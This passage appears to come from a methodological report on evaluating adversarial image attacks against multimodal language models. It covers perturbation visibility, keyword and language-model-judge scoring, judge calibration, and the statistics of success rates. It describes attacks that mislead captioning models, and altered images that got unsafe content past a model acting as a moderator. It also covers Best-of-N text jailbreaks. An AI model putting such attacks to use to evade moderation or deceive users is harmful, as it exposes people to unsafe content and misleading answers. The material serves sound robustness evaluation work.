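|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with the ST add-on | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with the ST add-on | 0.042 | 4.83 |

At the same success rate, the LPIPS scores differ almost eightfold. The first three attacks were designed to be stealthy. The other two are strong general attacks combined with ST, an addition by Dai and colleagues that discourages changes from clustering at the perturbation limit.

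The results for ST also show that the maximum pixel change is a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. At 16/255, ST lowered MI-FGSM's LPIPS score by 31%, from 0.289 to 0.198, and slightly raised its success rate. In most of the experiments, the largest change equaled the full budget with or without ST, but the number of pixel values at that limit probably differed.

The average success rates include the surrogate, ResNet-50, so they can overstate transfer. If PGD fooled ResNet-50 every time, its average on the other seven classifiers was about 22%. Under the same assumption, excluding the surrogate would lower OPS's average from 96.1% to 95.5%. Two attacks with the same average may therefore transfer at different rates, especially when the average is low.

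The study also leaves open whether the pattern holds for targeted attacks on multimodal models. In a rough check using results from Nie and colleagues, O-Attack at 8/255 had about the same average success rate as the older FOA attack at 16/255 (47.7% and 46.2%), with an RMS change of 6.3 steps instead of 10.3. This fits the argument that stronger attacks can be less visible at equal success, although the two averages were probably computed over different numbers of images and RMS is not a perceptual measure.

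### Asking people

Dai and colleagues collected no human judgements and call such studies the natural next step. Nie and colleagues describe O-Attack's perturbations as less perceptible than those of leading earlier attacks, but they support this only with mean and RMS changes and example pictures. At a budget of 16/255, O-Attack's RMS change was smaller than those of MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 but larger than those of M-Attack and FOA. Shahgir and colleagues show examples but do not measure visibility. These papers therefore do not show how often a person would notice the change.

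A tester can find out with a small experiment. Participants see the original and the altered picture side by side, in random order, and pick the altered one. Someone who sees no difference will guess right half the time. If c is the share of correct answers, the share of trials in which people really saw the change is roughly

seen = 2c − 1

With invented numbers, 70% correct answers would mean that people saw the change in about 40% of trials and guessed in the rest.

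A side-by-side test is stricter than most real situations, because people who see an altered picture rarely have the original. In a second test, participants can view one picture at a time, with half of the pictures unaltered, and say whether anything looks wrong. They will flag some of the unaltered pictures too, and the rate at which they do so is the baseline. Participants can also describe what they see, which reveals whether they notice the outline of the target.

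Both tests should include pictures with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. If people notice the noise as often as the attack, the budget is too large for any perturbation that uses all of it, and a better-designed attack may not help much.

### When the change has to be invisible

Hiding the change matters most when someone other than the attacker submits the picture. Suppose a seller posts an altered product photo and a shopper asks an assistant about it. The shopper can see both the photo and the answer, so visible outlines of another object might reveal the attack. Some visible change may still be acceptable to the attacker, since light speckle may pass for poor compression. The relevant test is therefore whether people distrust the picture when they see it alone.

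When the attacker is the user, they may only need to deceive the model. Nie and colleagues tested whether altered pictures of violence, sexual content and other unsafe material could get past a model acting as a moderator. GPT-5.5's average detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%. Someone evading such a filter needs the audience to recognise the content, but may not mind if the picture looks grainy. That attacker has no reason to stop at 16/255, so a success rate measured at that budget can understate the risk.

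People can also alter their own pictures for protection. Shahgir and colleagues mention making CAPTCHAs harder for machines, hiding faces from recognition software and preventing unauthorised use of pictures for AI training. A CAPTCHA can look badly distorted as long as people can still solve it, but someone sharing a portrait will probably accept much less distortion.

The tester should therefore choose the budget to fit the scenario and state who, if anyone, will look at the picture. A low perceptual score is irrelevant if nobody will see it. But if the shopper in the first example will see it, a high success rate at 16/255 is weak evidence of danger until someone has looked at the pictures.

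### What to report

The main result should be a curve of success rate against budget, with points at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 at least. The tester should use the same source and target images at every budget but recompute the perturbations each time. Readers can then find the budget an attack needs to reach a given success rate. Linear interpolation between the averages that Nie and colleagues report gives 50% success at about 8.5/255 for O-Attack and about 10.4/255 for MPCAttack. M-Attack doesn't reach 50% even at 16/255.

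At each point, the tester should give the mean and RMS changes and two perceptual measures, one that compares the altered picture with the original, such as LPIPS, and one that scores the altered picture alone, such as NIQE. An average can hide a few pictures with very conspicuous changes, so the score of the worst tenth is also useful. For NIQE, the tester should include the score of the unaltered pictures, because some photographs score badly without any alteration.

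Papers should also include full-size examples next to their originals. The tester should pick them at random and add at least one with a large smooth area, where speckle is hardest to hide. Li and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both print perturbations amplified five times, which makes the pattern clear but exaggerates its visibility. Thumbnails understate it, because shrinking a picture smooths away fine speckle. Readers can judge the visibility from image files at the resolution the victim received.

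## Scoring free-text answers with keywords and language-model judges

Every answer has to be scored against the tester's definition of success. The evaluation in the PRAF-Attack paper covered eight attacks on twelve models with 1,000 image pairs, which makes 96,000 answers. Reading one every ten seconds would take a person 33 eight-hour days. Researchers therefore automate the scoring by looking for keywords or by having a language model compare two descriptions. Both methods make mistakes, which can change a success rate by more than the difference between two competing attacks.

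### The keyword matching rate

Li and colleagues introduced the keyword matching rate (KMR) together with M-Attack. Earlier papers had checked whether the victim's answer named the target image's main object, but each tester decided what that object was and which words matched it. KMR replaces this with a fixed procedure:

1. A person writes several keywords for each target image. In the paper's example, a picture of a child eating cake gets "kid, eating, cake".
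2. The victim describes the adversarial image.
3. GPT-4o receives the description and the keywords, and lists every keyword that has a match in the description.
4. The tester divides the number of matched keywords by the number written. The attempt succeeds if this share reaches a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0.

Suppose the victim's answer is "A young boy sits at a table with a slice of cake". The keyword "kid" matches "boy" and "cake" appears in the answer, but nothing matches "eating". The share of keywords matched is two thirds, so the attempt succeeds at the first two thresholds and fails at the third.

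Li and colleagues describe the thresholds as matching at least one keyword, over half of them, and all of them. That is correct for a list of three keywords, but with five, a single match is 20% and misses the lowest threshold, so the standard depends on the length of the list.

The table shows their results on 100 images at a budget of 16/255. The last column is the success rate according to a language-model judge, with a similarity threshold of 0.3.

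| Attack and victim | KMR at 0.25 | KMR at 0.5 | KMR at 1.0 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| M-Attack on Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| AttackVLM on GPT-4o | 8% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| AttackVLM on Gemini 2.0 | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| AttackVLM on Claude 3.5 | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 13% or 95% for the same images, depending on how the answers were scored. For at least 13 of the 100 images, the judge counted a success although less than a quarter of the keywords matched. This can happen because captions that share only a theme can reach a similarity of 0.3. A caption about balloons at a party might count as a success for the picture of the child with the cake without matching any of its keywords.

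The choice of measure also affects how the victim models compare. GPT-4o was 17 points more vulnerable than Gemini 2.0 by the judge's scores, but the two differed by one image when success required matching at least half of the keywords.

### Keywords that match by chance

AttackVLM, the older attack in the table, matched a keyword for 8% of images on GPT-4o at all three budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255), while its judged success rate was 2%, 1% and 2%. Over the same budgets, M-Attack's keyword match rate rose from 30% to 74% and then to 82%. If AttackVLM's perturbations had been causing the matches, a budget four times as large should have produced more of them. The constant 8% more likely comes from descriptions that would have matched a keyword without any attack.

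Such matches are easy to get. If the target image shows a kid eating cake and the source image shows a kid on a swing, a correct description of the source already contains one of the target's three keywords, which counts as a success at the lowest threshold.

The floor varies between attacks. AdvDiffVLM matched a keyword for 2% of images on GPT-4o and for none on Claude 3.5. With 100 images, chance may explain part of the gap between 2% and 8%, and AdvDiffVLM may also have distorted the descriptions so much that they contained fewer ordinary words. Scoring the victim model's descriptions of the unaltered source images against the same keywords would measure the floor directly, but the paper's comparison tables don't include those scores.

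A floor of 8% matters little for an attack that scores 82%, but a great deal for weak attacks and small perturbation budgets. On Claude 3.5 at 8/255, M-Attack matched a keyword for 8% of images and AttackVLM for 5%, so most of M-Attack's apparent success may be background matches.

### Synonyms, negation and the choice of keywords

GPT-4o is instructed to look for the exact keyword first and then for words with a similar meaning. The instructions give "chew" for "bite" and "snow-covered" for "snow" as examples. Some leeway is necessary because a victim model may write "child" or "toddler" where the list has "kid". But the instructions don't limit this leeway, so GPT-4o could also accept "person" for "kid" or "dessert" for "cake". KMR therefore depends on a language model's judgement too. Its advantage is that GPT-4o must copy out the words it matched, so a person can check each decision in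 seconds. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the outputs this way.

The instructions have no rule for negation. "There is no cake on the plate" and "a hat decorated to look like a cake" both contain the keyword "cake", though neither reports an actual cake. Captions of 20 words rarely include such phrases, but longer answers do, especially those that mention something odd and describe what the picture resembles. A tester can reduce the problem by asking the matcher whether the description says the object is present.

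Words such as "man", "standing" and "table" fit a large share of photographs, so they probably produce much of the floor. One remedy is to delete any keyword that also fits the source image. Another is to require a match for the keyword that names the main object.

The result also depends on who writes the list. Someone else might describe the child's picture as "boy, birthday, chocolate cake, candles, fork". The answer about a boy with a slice of cake would then match one of five keywords (20%), or two (40%) if the matcher accepts "cake" for "chocolate cake", down from 67%. The writers should see only the target images, finish before the attack runs, and follow a rule about how many keywords to write and how specific to make them.

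When Li and colleagues extended their test to 1,000 images, they considered writing keywords too laborious, so they reported success rates based on the language-model judge's scores at several thresholds instead.

### How a language-model judge scores an answer

In the usual procedure, the victim captions both the adversarial image and the target image, typically in one sentence of at most 20 words. A second language model, the judge, receives the two captions without the images and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The attempt succeeds if the score reaches a threshold.

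The victim model captions the target image so that its word choices affect both captions equally. If it calls every dog "an animal", it will use the same word for a dog target, and a successful attack won't lose points for it. But any mistake the victim makes about the target becomes part of the standard. If it captions a wolf target as a dog, an attack that makes it describe the adversarial image as a wolf may lose points, even though that description matches the true target.

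Li and colleagues published their judge's instructions, and both Shahgir and colleagues and *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* use the same scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects, or no connection in meaning |
| 0.3–0.5 | Related but not highly similar: the same general theme |
| 0.5–0.7 | The same subject from another perspective, or with details missing |
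| 0.7–0.8 | The same subject and core meaning, with some different details |
| 0.8–0.9 | The same subject in closely related descriptions |
| 1.0 | Almost the same meaning |

A score of 0.5 belongs to two bands, one for a shared theme and one for a shared subject. Because 0.5 is also the most common threshold, the scale is least clear for borderline cases.

The instructions also tell the judge to ignore fine details and give a high score when one caption adds information that doesn't contradict the other. Suppose the source shows a dog, the target shows a sports car, and the victim's caption is "A dog beside a red sports car". The dog is extra information that doesn't contradict the car, so the judge may treat a mixture of the two images as a full success. To count mixed answers separately, a tester needs to ask the judge a second question, such as whether the caption also describes the source.

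Judges do not use the whole scale. In M-Attack's results on 1,000 images, the success rates are identical at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and again at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge's scores must have clustered at a few values. On GPT-4o, the rate falls from 61.4% at 0.5 to 39.9% at 0.6. If every attempt that passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6 scored exactly 0.5, a rule of "at least 0.5" would give 61.4% and "more than 0.5" would give 39.9%.

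Shahgir and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5, while *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) requires more than 0.5.

### What the threshold changes

Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success in their main results. By 2026, the usual threshold was 0.5. Yuan and colleagues say they follow M-Attack's scoring procedure, but they use the 0.5 threshold. A reader who takes their description literally could easily compare success rates that are defined differently.

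*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reports results at five thresholds. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

| Attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 6.4% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 83.9% | 69.5% | 59.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| MPCAttack | 87.9% | 70.9% | 61.3% | 38.3% | 11.0% |
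| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |

M-Attack's rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 are all within seven percentage points of those Li and colleagues found, so two groups can get similar numbers from this kind of scoring if they use the same threshold. In the same paper, M-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 falls from 23.0% at 0.5 to 2.1% at 0.8, an elevenfold drop, compared with a threefold drop on GPT-4o.

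PRAF-Attack leads M-Attack at every threshold, by 24 points at 0.5, 35 points at 0.7 and 14 points at 0.9. The ratio of their rates rises steadily with the threshold, from 1.4 to 3.2. Researchers could therefore choose the threshold and measure that make their attack look best without reporting anything false.

When two attacks are close, the threshold can reverse their order. MPCAttack is four points ahead of M-Attack-v2 at a threshold of 0.5 and about one point behind at 0.8, though the one-point gap could be chance. On Claude 3.5, Li and colleagues found that AnyAttack scored 21.1% and M-Attack 19.4% at 0.3, but at 0.5 AnyAttack scored 4.6% and M-Attack 5.5%.

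The ranking of victims can also change with the threshold, and by much more. At 0.5, PRAF-Attack succeeded on 90.2% of pairs with MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 88.6% with LLaVA-1.6-13B. At 0.9, the rates were 13.2% and 39.5%. LLaVA-1.6 had the highest rate of the six open victims at 0.9 for every attack that succeeded at all, so the cause is probably LLaVA-1.6 rather than any one attack. It may write shorter or more formulaic captions, so that two captions with similar content have almost the same wording. In that case, the strictest threshold partly measures how varied a victim's captions are.

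For an attacker who wants the victim model to name the target's main object, 0.5 is the threshold that fits the published scale. A threshold of 0.3 also counts answers that share only a theme with the target, while 0.9 requires nearly identical captions, which few attackers need. The levels of attack success, from changed wording to an exact phrase, do not correspond exactly to points on the scale, so the tester still has to check a sample of answers near the threshold by hand.

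### Two judges on the same captions

Shahgir and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having two language models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, score the same 36,000 pairs of captions. Any difference in the scores therefore comes from the judges. The captions came from six open victim models, three sets of 1,000 image pairs, and PRAF-Attack run with and without SPARK's starting perturbation.

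The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.937, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. GPT-6.1 Terra's scores were 0.116 higher on average. The table shows the average success rates at a threshold of 0.5.

| Test images | Judge | PRAF-Attack | With SPARK | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used to train SPARK | Qwen3.8-27B | 72.6% | 76.2% | +3.7 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 82.4% | 85.3% | +2.9 |
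| ImageNet, other classes | Qwen3.8-27B | 69.5% | 74.3% | +4.8 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 80.2% | 84.1% | +3.8 |
| ObjectNet | Qwen3.8-27B | 53.6% | 59.6% | +5.9 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.6% | 73.0% | +4.4 |

PRAF-Attack's success rate on the first set was 72.6% or 82.4%, depending on the judge. On ObjectNet, the two judges' rates differed by 15 points. These gaps are compatible with the high correlation between the judges' scores, because adding a constant to one judge's scores doesn't change the correlation. If one judge's scores were all 0.116 higher than the other's, the correlation would be 1, but pairs that the stricter judge scored between 0.384 and 0.5 would count as failures under that judge and successes under the other.

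SPARK produced a gain for all six victims on all three test sets with both judges. The gain in average similarity was nearly the same with each judge, at 0.029 and 0.028 on the first set. But the gain in success rate was about a fifth smaller with the more lenient judge. Shahgir and colleagues explain that this judge already counted most pairs as successes without SPARK, leaving fewer failures to convert.

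The size of the gain varied much more between judges for individual victim models. On Gemma 4 12B, SPARK added 5.5 points on the first test set when scored by one judge and 2.0 when scored by the other.

Comparisons between victims were also less stable. On ObjectNet, with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, PRAF-Attack without SPARK succeeded slightly less often on Gemma 4 (62.9%) than on Qwen3-VL (64.4%). With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, it succeeded more often on Gemma 4 (81.0%) than on Qwen3-VL (76.1%). Switching to GPT-6.1 Terra, the more lenient judge, added 18 points for Gemma 4 but 12 for Qwen3-VL, so subtracting a constant from every rate can't correct for a judge's leniency.

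This experiment compares the judges with each other, not with people. It shows how much the result depends on the judge, but not which judge is closer to what a person would decide or whether both make the same mistakes.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often a judge errs, the reported rate can be corrected. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the expected rate. It uses α, the true probability of success, and two properties of the judge:

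- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes.

Out of all attempts, a share α are real successes, and the judge counts TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α are real failures, and the judge wrongly counts FPR of them. Adding the two groups gives

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

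Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a reported rate of 30% becomes

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%

and a reported rate of 12% becomes 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5%. The first attack appeared to be two and a half times as successful as the second, but after the correction it is ten times as successful.

The correction can also raise a rate. With the same judge, a measured rate of 50% stays at 50%, but 80% becomes 87.5% because the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports when the success rate is high. A judge with equal error rates in both directions therefore understates the success of strong attacks and overstates that of weak ones.

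When the reported rate is low, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate (FPR). If the FPR in the example were 0.08 instead of 0.10, the reported 12% would be corrected to 4.9%, and if it were 0.12, to zero. Over the same range of FPRs, the reported 30% would be corrected to between 23% and 27%. A reported rate below the FPR gives a negative corrected rate, which means that either the data contain no sign of real success or the FPR estimate is too high.

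The formula also works for keywords. If 8% of failed attempts match a keyword by chance and the keywords miss no real successes, the formula lowers M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 82% to 80.4% and AttackVLM's from 8% to zero.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Papers that validate a judge often report only its overall accuracy, which can be misleading. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true success probability of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the expected success rate measured with that judge is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

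The numbers imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

The judge makes the same number of errors on both systems, but it mostly misses real successes for System A and mostly counts failures as successes for System B. This makes System A's measured success rate too low and System B's too high. A larger test would only make the false difference look more certain.

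Chouldechova and colleagues cite several cases from text jailbreaking in which a judge's errors depended on which model it was judging. In one case, two kinds of judge often misread Claude 2.1's characteristic safe response as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could shift a safety judge's error rate by as much as 0.24.

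Captions have less room to vary in style than long answers, but similar problems are likely. One victim model may write "a red car" while another writes "what appears to be a vehicle, partly obscured by noise", which is harder to match with a clean description of the target. Attacks can also differ, because one that produces many mixed captions gives the judge more borderline cases. A tester therefore needs the judge's error rates for each victim and each attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

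### An audit of judges against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest check of this kind among these works. It covers text attacks that try to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They then compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, counting the top three points as harmful.

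People labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 of these answers, or about 22%, as harmful, so nearly four in five were false alarms. The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but it also reports that the number of answers falls from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end, which is consistent with 22%.

The researchers tested the other four judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges often did little better than that. On answers to unmodified requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Adjusting the thresholds did not solve the problem, and neither did combining the judges, because they often gave the same wrong answer.

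The phrase "coin flip" describes the judges' performance only on hard cases. The researchers labelled only flagged answers, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The judges would probably have been right much more often on a complete set of answers. The selection was still reasonable, since labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have taught the researchers little.

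It also means that the audit can estimate a judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real, but not how many real successes it misses. The researchers corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the precision. In terms of the earlier formula,

ASR × precision = TPR × α

so this removes false successes without restoring missed ones. For the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a reported 30% has a precision of 75%. Multiplying gives 22.5%, somewhat below the true 25%.

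In the paper's leading example, the correction reversed the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. It tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and succeeds if the judge flags any answer. With that many attempts, even a rare judging error is likely to occur at least once. If a judge had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, 1,000 harmless answers would produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

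These error rates can't be applied to captioning attacks, because judging whether an answer gives real help with a harmful request is harder than judging whether two short captions describe the same object, and because most captioning tests make only one attempt per image. But the audit is good evidence that a judge can do well in its original validation and badly on the answers that attacks produce. Anyone who borrows a judge for adversarial images therefore has to check it on captions of such images.

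### How to calibrate a judge

Calibrating the judge means measuring its errors on the answers it will score and using those errors to correct the result. The steps below add a few days of work to a typical test.

1. **Write the labelling rule.** Two people label each answer in the sample without seeing the judge's score or the name of the attack. They see the victim's answer and the target image, and decide whether the answer meets the criterion. If they often disagree, the criterion is too vague for a judge to apply either.
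2. **Sample every combination of victim and attack.** The sample must include answers that the judge rejected, because otherwise it can't reveal missed successes. How many labels this takes depends on how wide a confidence interval the tester can accept.
3. **Estimate the true rate.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 300 of 1,000 answers. People check 100 of the accepted answers and confirm 75, then check 100 of the rejected ones and find 4 real successes. The estimate is 0.75 × 300 + 0.04 × 700 = 253 successes, or 25.3%. It implies a TPR of 225/253, or 89%, and an FPR of 75/747, or 10%.
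4. **Run the clean baseline.** The judge also scores the victim's captions of the unaltered source images, and people should look at any successes. Some will be judge errors, and others will be pairs that really do show similar things, which the tester can remove from the test. The false-positive rate on clean captions may be too low for adversarial images, whose captions are more often vague or mixed, so the baseline does not replace the second step.
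5. **Publish the distribution of scores.** A histogram lets readers apply their own threshold and shows whether many scores lie on the boundary. The paper should also state whether a score equal to the threshold counts. If the tester uses the labels to choose the threshold, a separate set of labels has to measure the errors.
6. **Record the judge exactly.** This includes the full instructions for the captions and the comparison, the judge's name and version, its settings and the date. A commercial provider may update a model, so the tester should keep a fixed set of labelled captions and score it again before each new test. If those scores have moved, the old and new success rates are not comparable until the tester has recalibrated.

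The tester should also publish the captions so that anyone can rescore them with a better judge, even after the company has withdrawn the victim model that generated them.

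## How many images, attempts and victim models are needed

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate is uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of images, attempts and victim models.

### The margin of error on one success rate

The best-known results for M-Attack come from 100 images. A 95% confidence interval shows how far such a result may be from the true rate, which is the rate on an unlimited supply of similar images. If many testers each sampled their own images and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

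The Wilson interval suits success rates because it still works when nearly all attempts succeed or fail. For an observed rate p on n images, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 95 successes in 100, the formula gives (0.969 ± 0.047) / 1.038, or 89% to 98%. The table applies it to results that Li and colleagues report.

| Attack and victim | Successes in 100 | 95% interval |
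|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| M-Attack on Gemini 2.0 | 78 | 69% to 85% |
| M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | 29 | 21% to 39% |
| AttackVLM on Gemini 2.0 | 0 | 0% to 3.7% |

The last row shows that zero successes in 100 images is weak evidence that an attack never works. An attack with a 3% success rate will produce no successes in about one in twenty tests of that size. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give an interval of zero width here, wrongly implying that the attack is certain to fail.

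Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many images. Jia and colleagues measured a rate of 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash with 1,000 pairs, which gives an interval of 78.7% to 83.5%. This interval covers only the chance variation from sampling images, not any errors by the judge.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Suppose two groups test different attacks on separate sets of 100 images, and both success rates are near 50%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

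√( 0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100 ) = 7.1 points

The observed rates must therefore differ by about 1.96 × 7.1 = 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Testing both attacks on the same images can reveal smaller differences. Some images are easy for any attack and some are hard, and an image on which both attacks succeed or both fail gives no reason to prefer either. McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeded. If the attacks are equally strong, these images should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With invented numbers:

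| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 42 | 13 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 42 |

Attack A has a success rate of 55% and attack B has 45% on the same set of images. Only one attack succeeded on 16 of the images, A on 13 and B on 3. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This probability is the test's p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. The same ten-point gap would be unconvincing if the attacks had been tested on separate sets of images.

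Pairing helps less when the attacks succeed on different images. If 25 images fool the model only under the first attack and 15 only under the second, the gap is still ten points, but the p-value is 15%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same case for pairing when two language models answer the same questions.

### SPARK's tests on 3,000 pairs

Shahgir and colleagues give a good example of how to compare two attacks. They combined their three test sets into 3,000 image pairs and used McNemar's test, separately for each victim model, to compare PRAF-Attack with and without SPARK's starting perturbation.

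On Gemma 4 12B, with three surrogates and 300 optimisation steps, SPARK raised the success rate from 59.9% to 66.6%, a gain of 6.7 points with an interval of 4.9 to 8.5. The width of that interval implies that SPARK turned roughly 490 failures into successes and roughly 290 successes into failures, while the other 2,200 or so pairs had the same outcome both times. If the two rates had come from separate sets of 3,000 pairs, the interval would have been about a third wider, from 4.3 to 9.1.

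The paper reports 42 tests, half on success rates and half on average similarity scores. Even if SPARK had no effect, we would still expect about two of the 42 p-values to fall below the 5% threshold. Shahgir and colleagues therefore used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by 42, the next by 41, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

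Two of the 21 gains in success rate failed after this correction. Both came from the comparison at 600 steps, where PRAF-Attack without SPARK had more steps to narrow the difference. The table also includes a third result from that comparison, which passed.

| Victim | Gain in points | 95% interval | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 1.73 | 0.08 to 3.39 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
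| Phi-4-reasoning-vision 15B | 2.00 | 0.26 to 3.74 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 2.63 | 0.99 to 4.28 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Someone who had tested only InternVL3.5 or only Phi-4 would have called the gain significant. SPARK may still have affected these victims, even though the gains in success rate failed the correction. On InternVL3.5, the average similarity score rose by 0.015, which easily passed the correction. A success rate records only whether each score reached 0.5, so it discards information that the average keeps.

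Combining the three test sets can also hide differences between them. On GPT-6.1 Sol, with five surrogates, the gain over all 3,000 pairs was 4.3 points and remained significant after the correction. The gain was 4.9 and 7.2 points on the two ImageNet sets but 0.9 on ObjectNet, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 pairs. The combined test therefore supports a gain on that mixture of images, but not on each set separately.

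The correction has to cover every comparison the tester ran, including those the paper doesn't report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies Holm's method to all pairs of models for this reason.

Testers can also compare an attack with itself by running it twice with different random starts. If the two runs differ by four points, a four-point lead over a rival attack is weak evidence that the attack is better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in models' behaviour, includes a similar null test that compares two samples from the same model.

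### Many answers from few images

All these calculations assume that each trial adds new information. Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs of answers came from only seven images, so they amount to far fewer than 6,615 independent trials. If an image is easy to attack, the attack will probably succeed under many different questions, so the tester learns little from each additional success.

A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that would be equally informative is

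effective number = N / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

where N is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per image, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same image. With 100 images, ten questions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones.

An experiment on small image classifiers suggests that results for different attacks on the same picture can be highly correlated. Katzir and Elovici (2021, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*) made 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and tried every version on 100 victim models. The share of victims that a version fooled had a standard deviation of 0.45 across all 10,000 versions, but only 0.19 on average among versions of the same picture. Whether an attack transferred depended much more on the picture than on the perturbation.

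Squaring the two numbers suggests that up to about 80% of the variation was between pictures. With a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 adversarial images would give about as much information as 125 independent ones. The exact figure may not apply to multimodal models, but a tester with a fixed number of queries should generally use them on new images rather than on more versions of the same ones.

The remedy for the interval is to resample whole images:

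1. Draw as many images as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every answer that belongs to each drawn image, and calculate the success rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

To compare two attacks, the tester keeps the answers for both attacks on each drawn image and calculates the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly draws whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

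Resampling can't make up for having only seven test images, because seven are too few to show how much images vary. Images can also be related in less obvious ways, such as sharing a source and target class. Shahgir and colleagues assigned each source class one fixed target class, and the 1,000 pairs in their second ImageNet set come from 200 such combinations, about five pairs each. If some combinations are much easier than others, the 1,000 pairs give somewhat less information than 1,000 independent pairs would. Resampling combinations instead of pairs would show whether this matters.

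### Which images the test uses

Many papers on captioning attacks, including those by Li and colleagues and Nie and colleagues, take their source images from the same 2017 competition. This makes their results easier to compare, but the images are ordinary photographs, so even a very precise success rate on them may be a poor estimate of the rate on screenshots, receipts or product listings.

Shahgir and colleagues show how much the image collection can affect success rates. The table gives the rates for PRAF-Attack with five surrogates and without SPARK. The images in the last column come from ObjectNet, whose makers tried to remove the biases of ordinary photo datasets.

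| Victim | ImageNet, 800 classes | ImageNet, 200 other classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six open models | 72.6% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Average of three frontier models | 48.8% | 45.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 30.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 64.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 41.6% | 28.3% |

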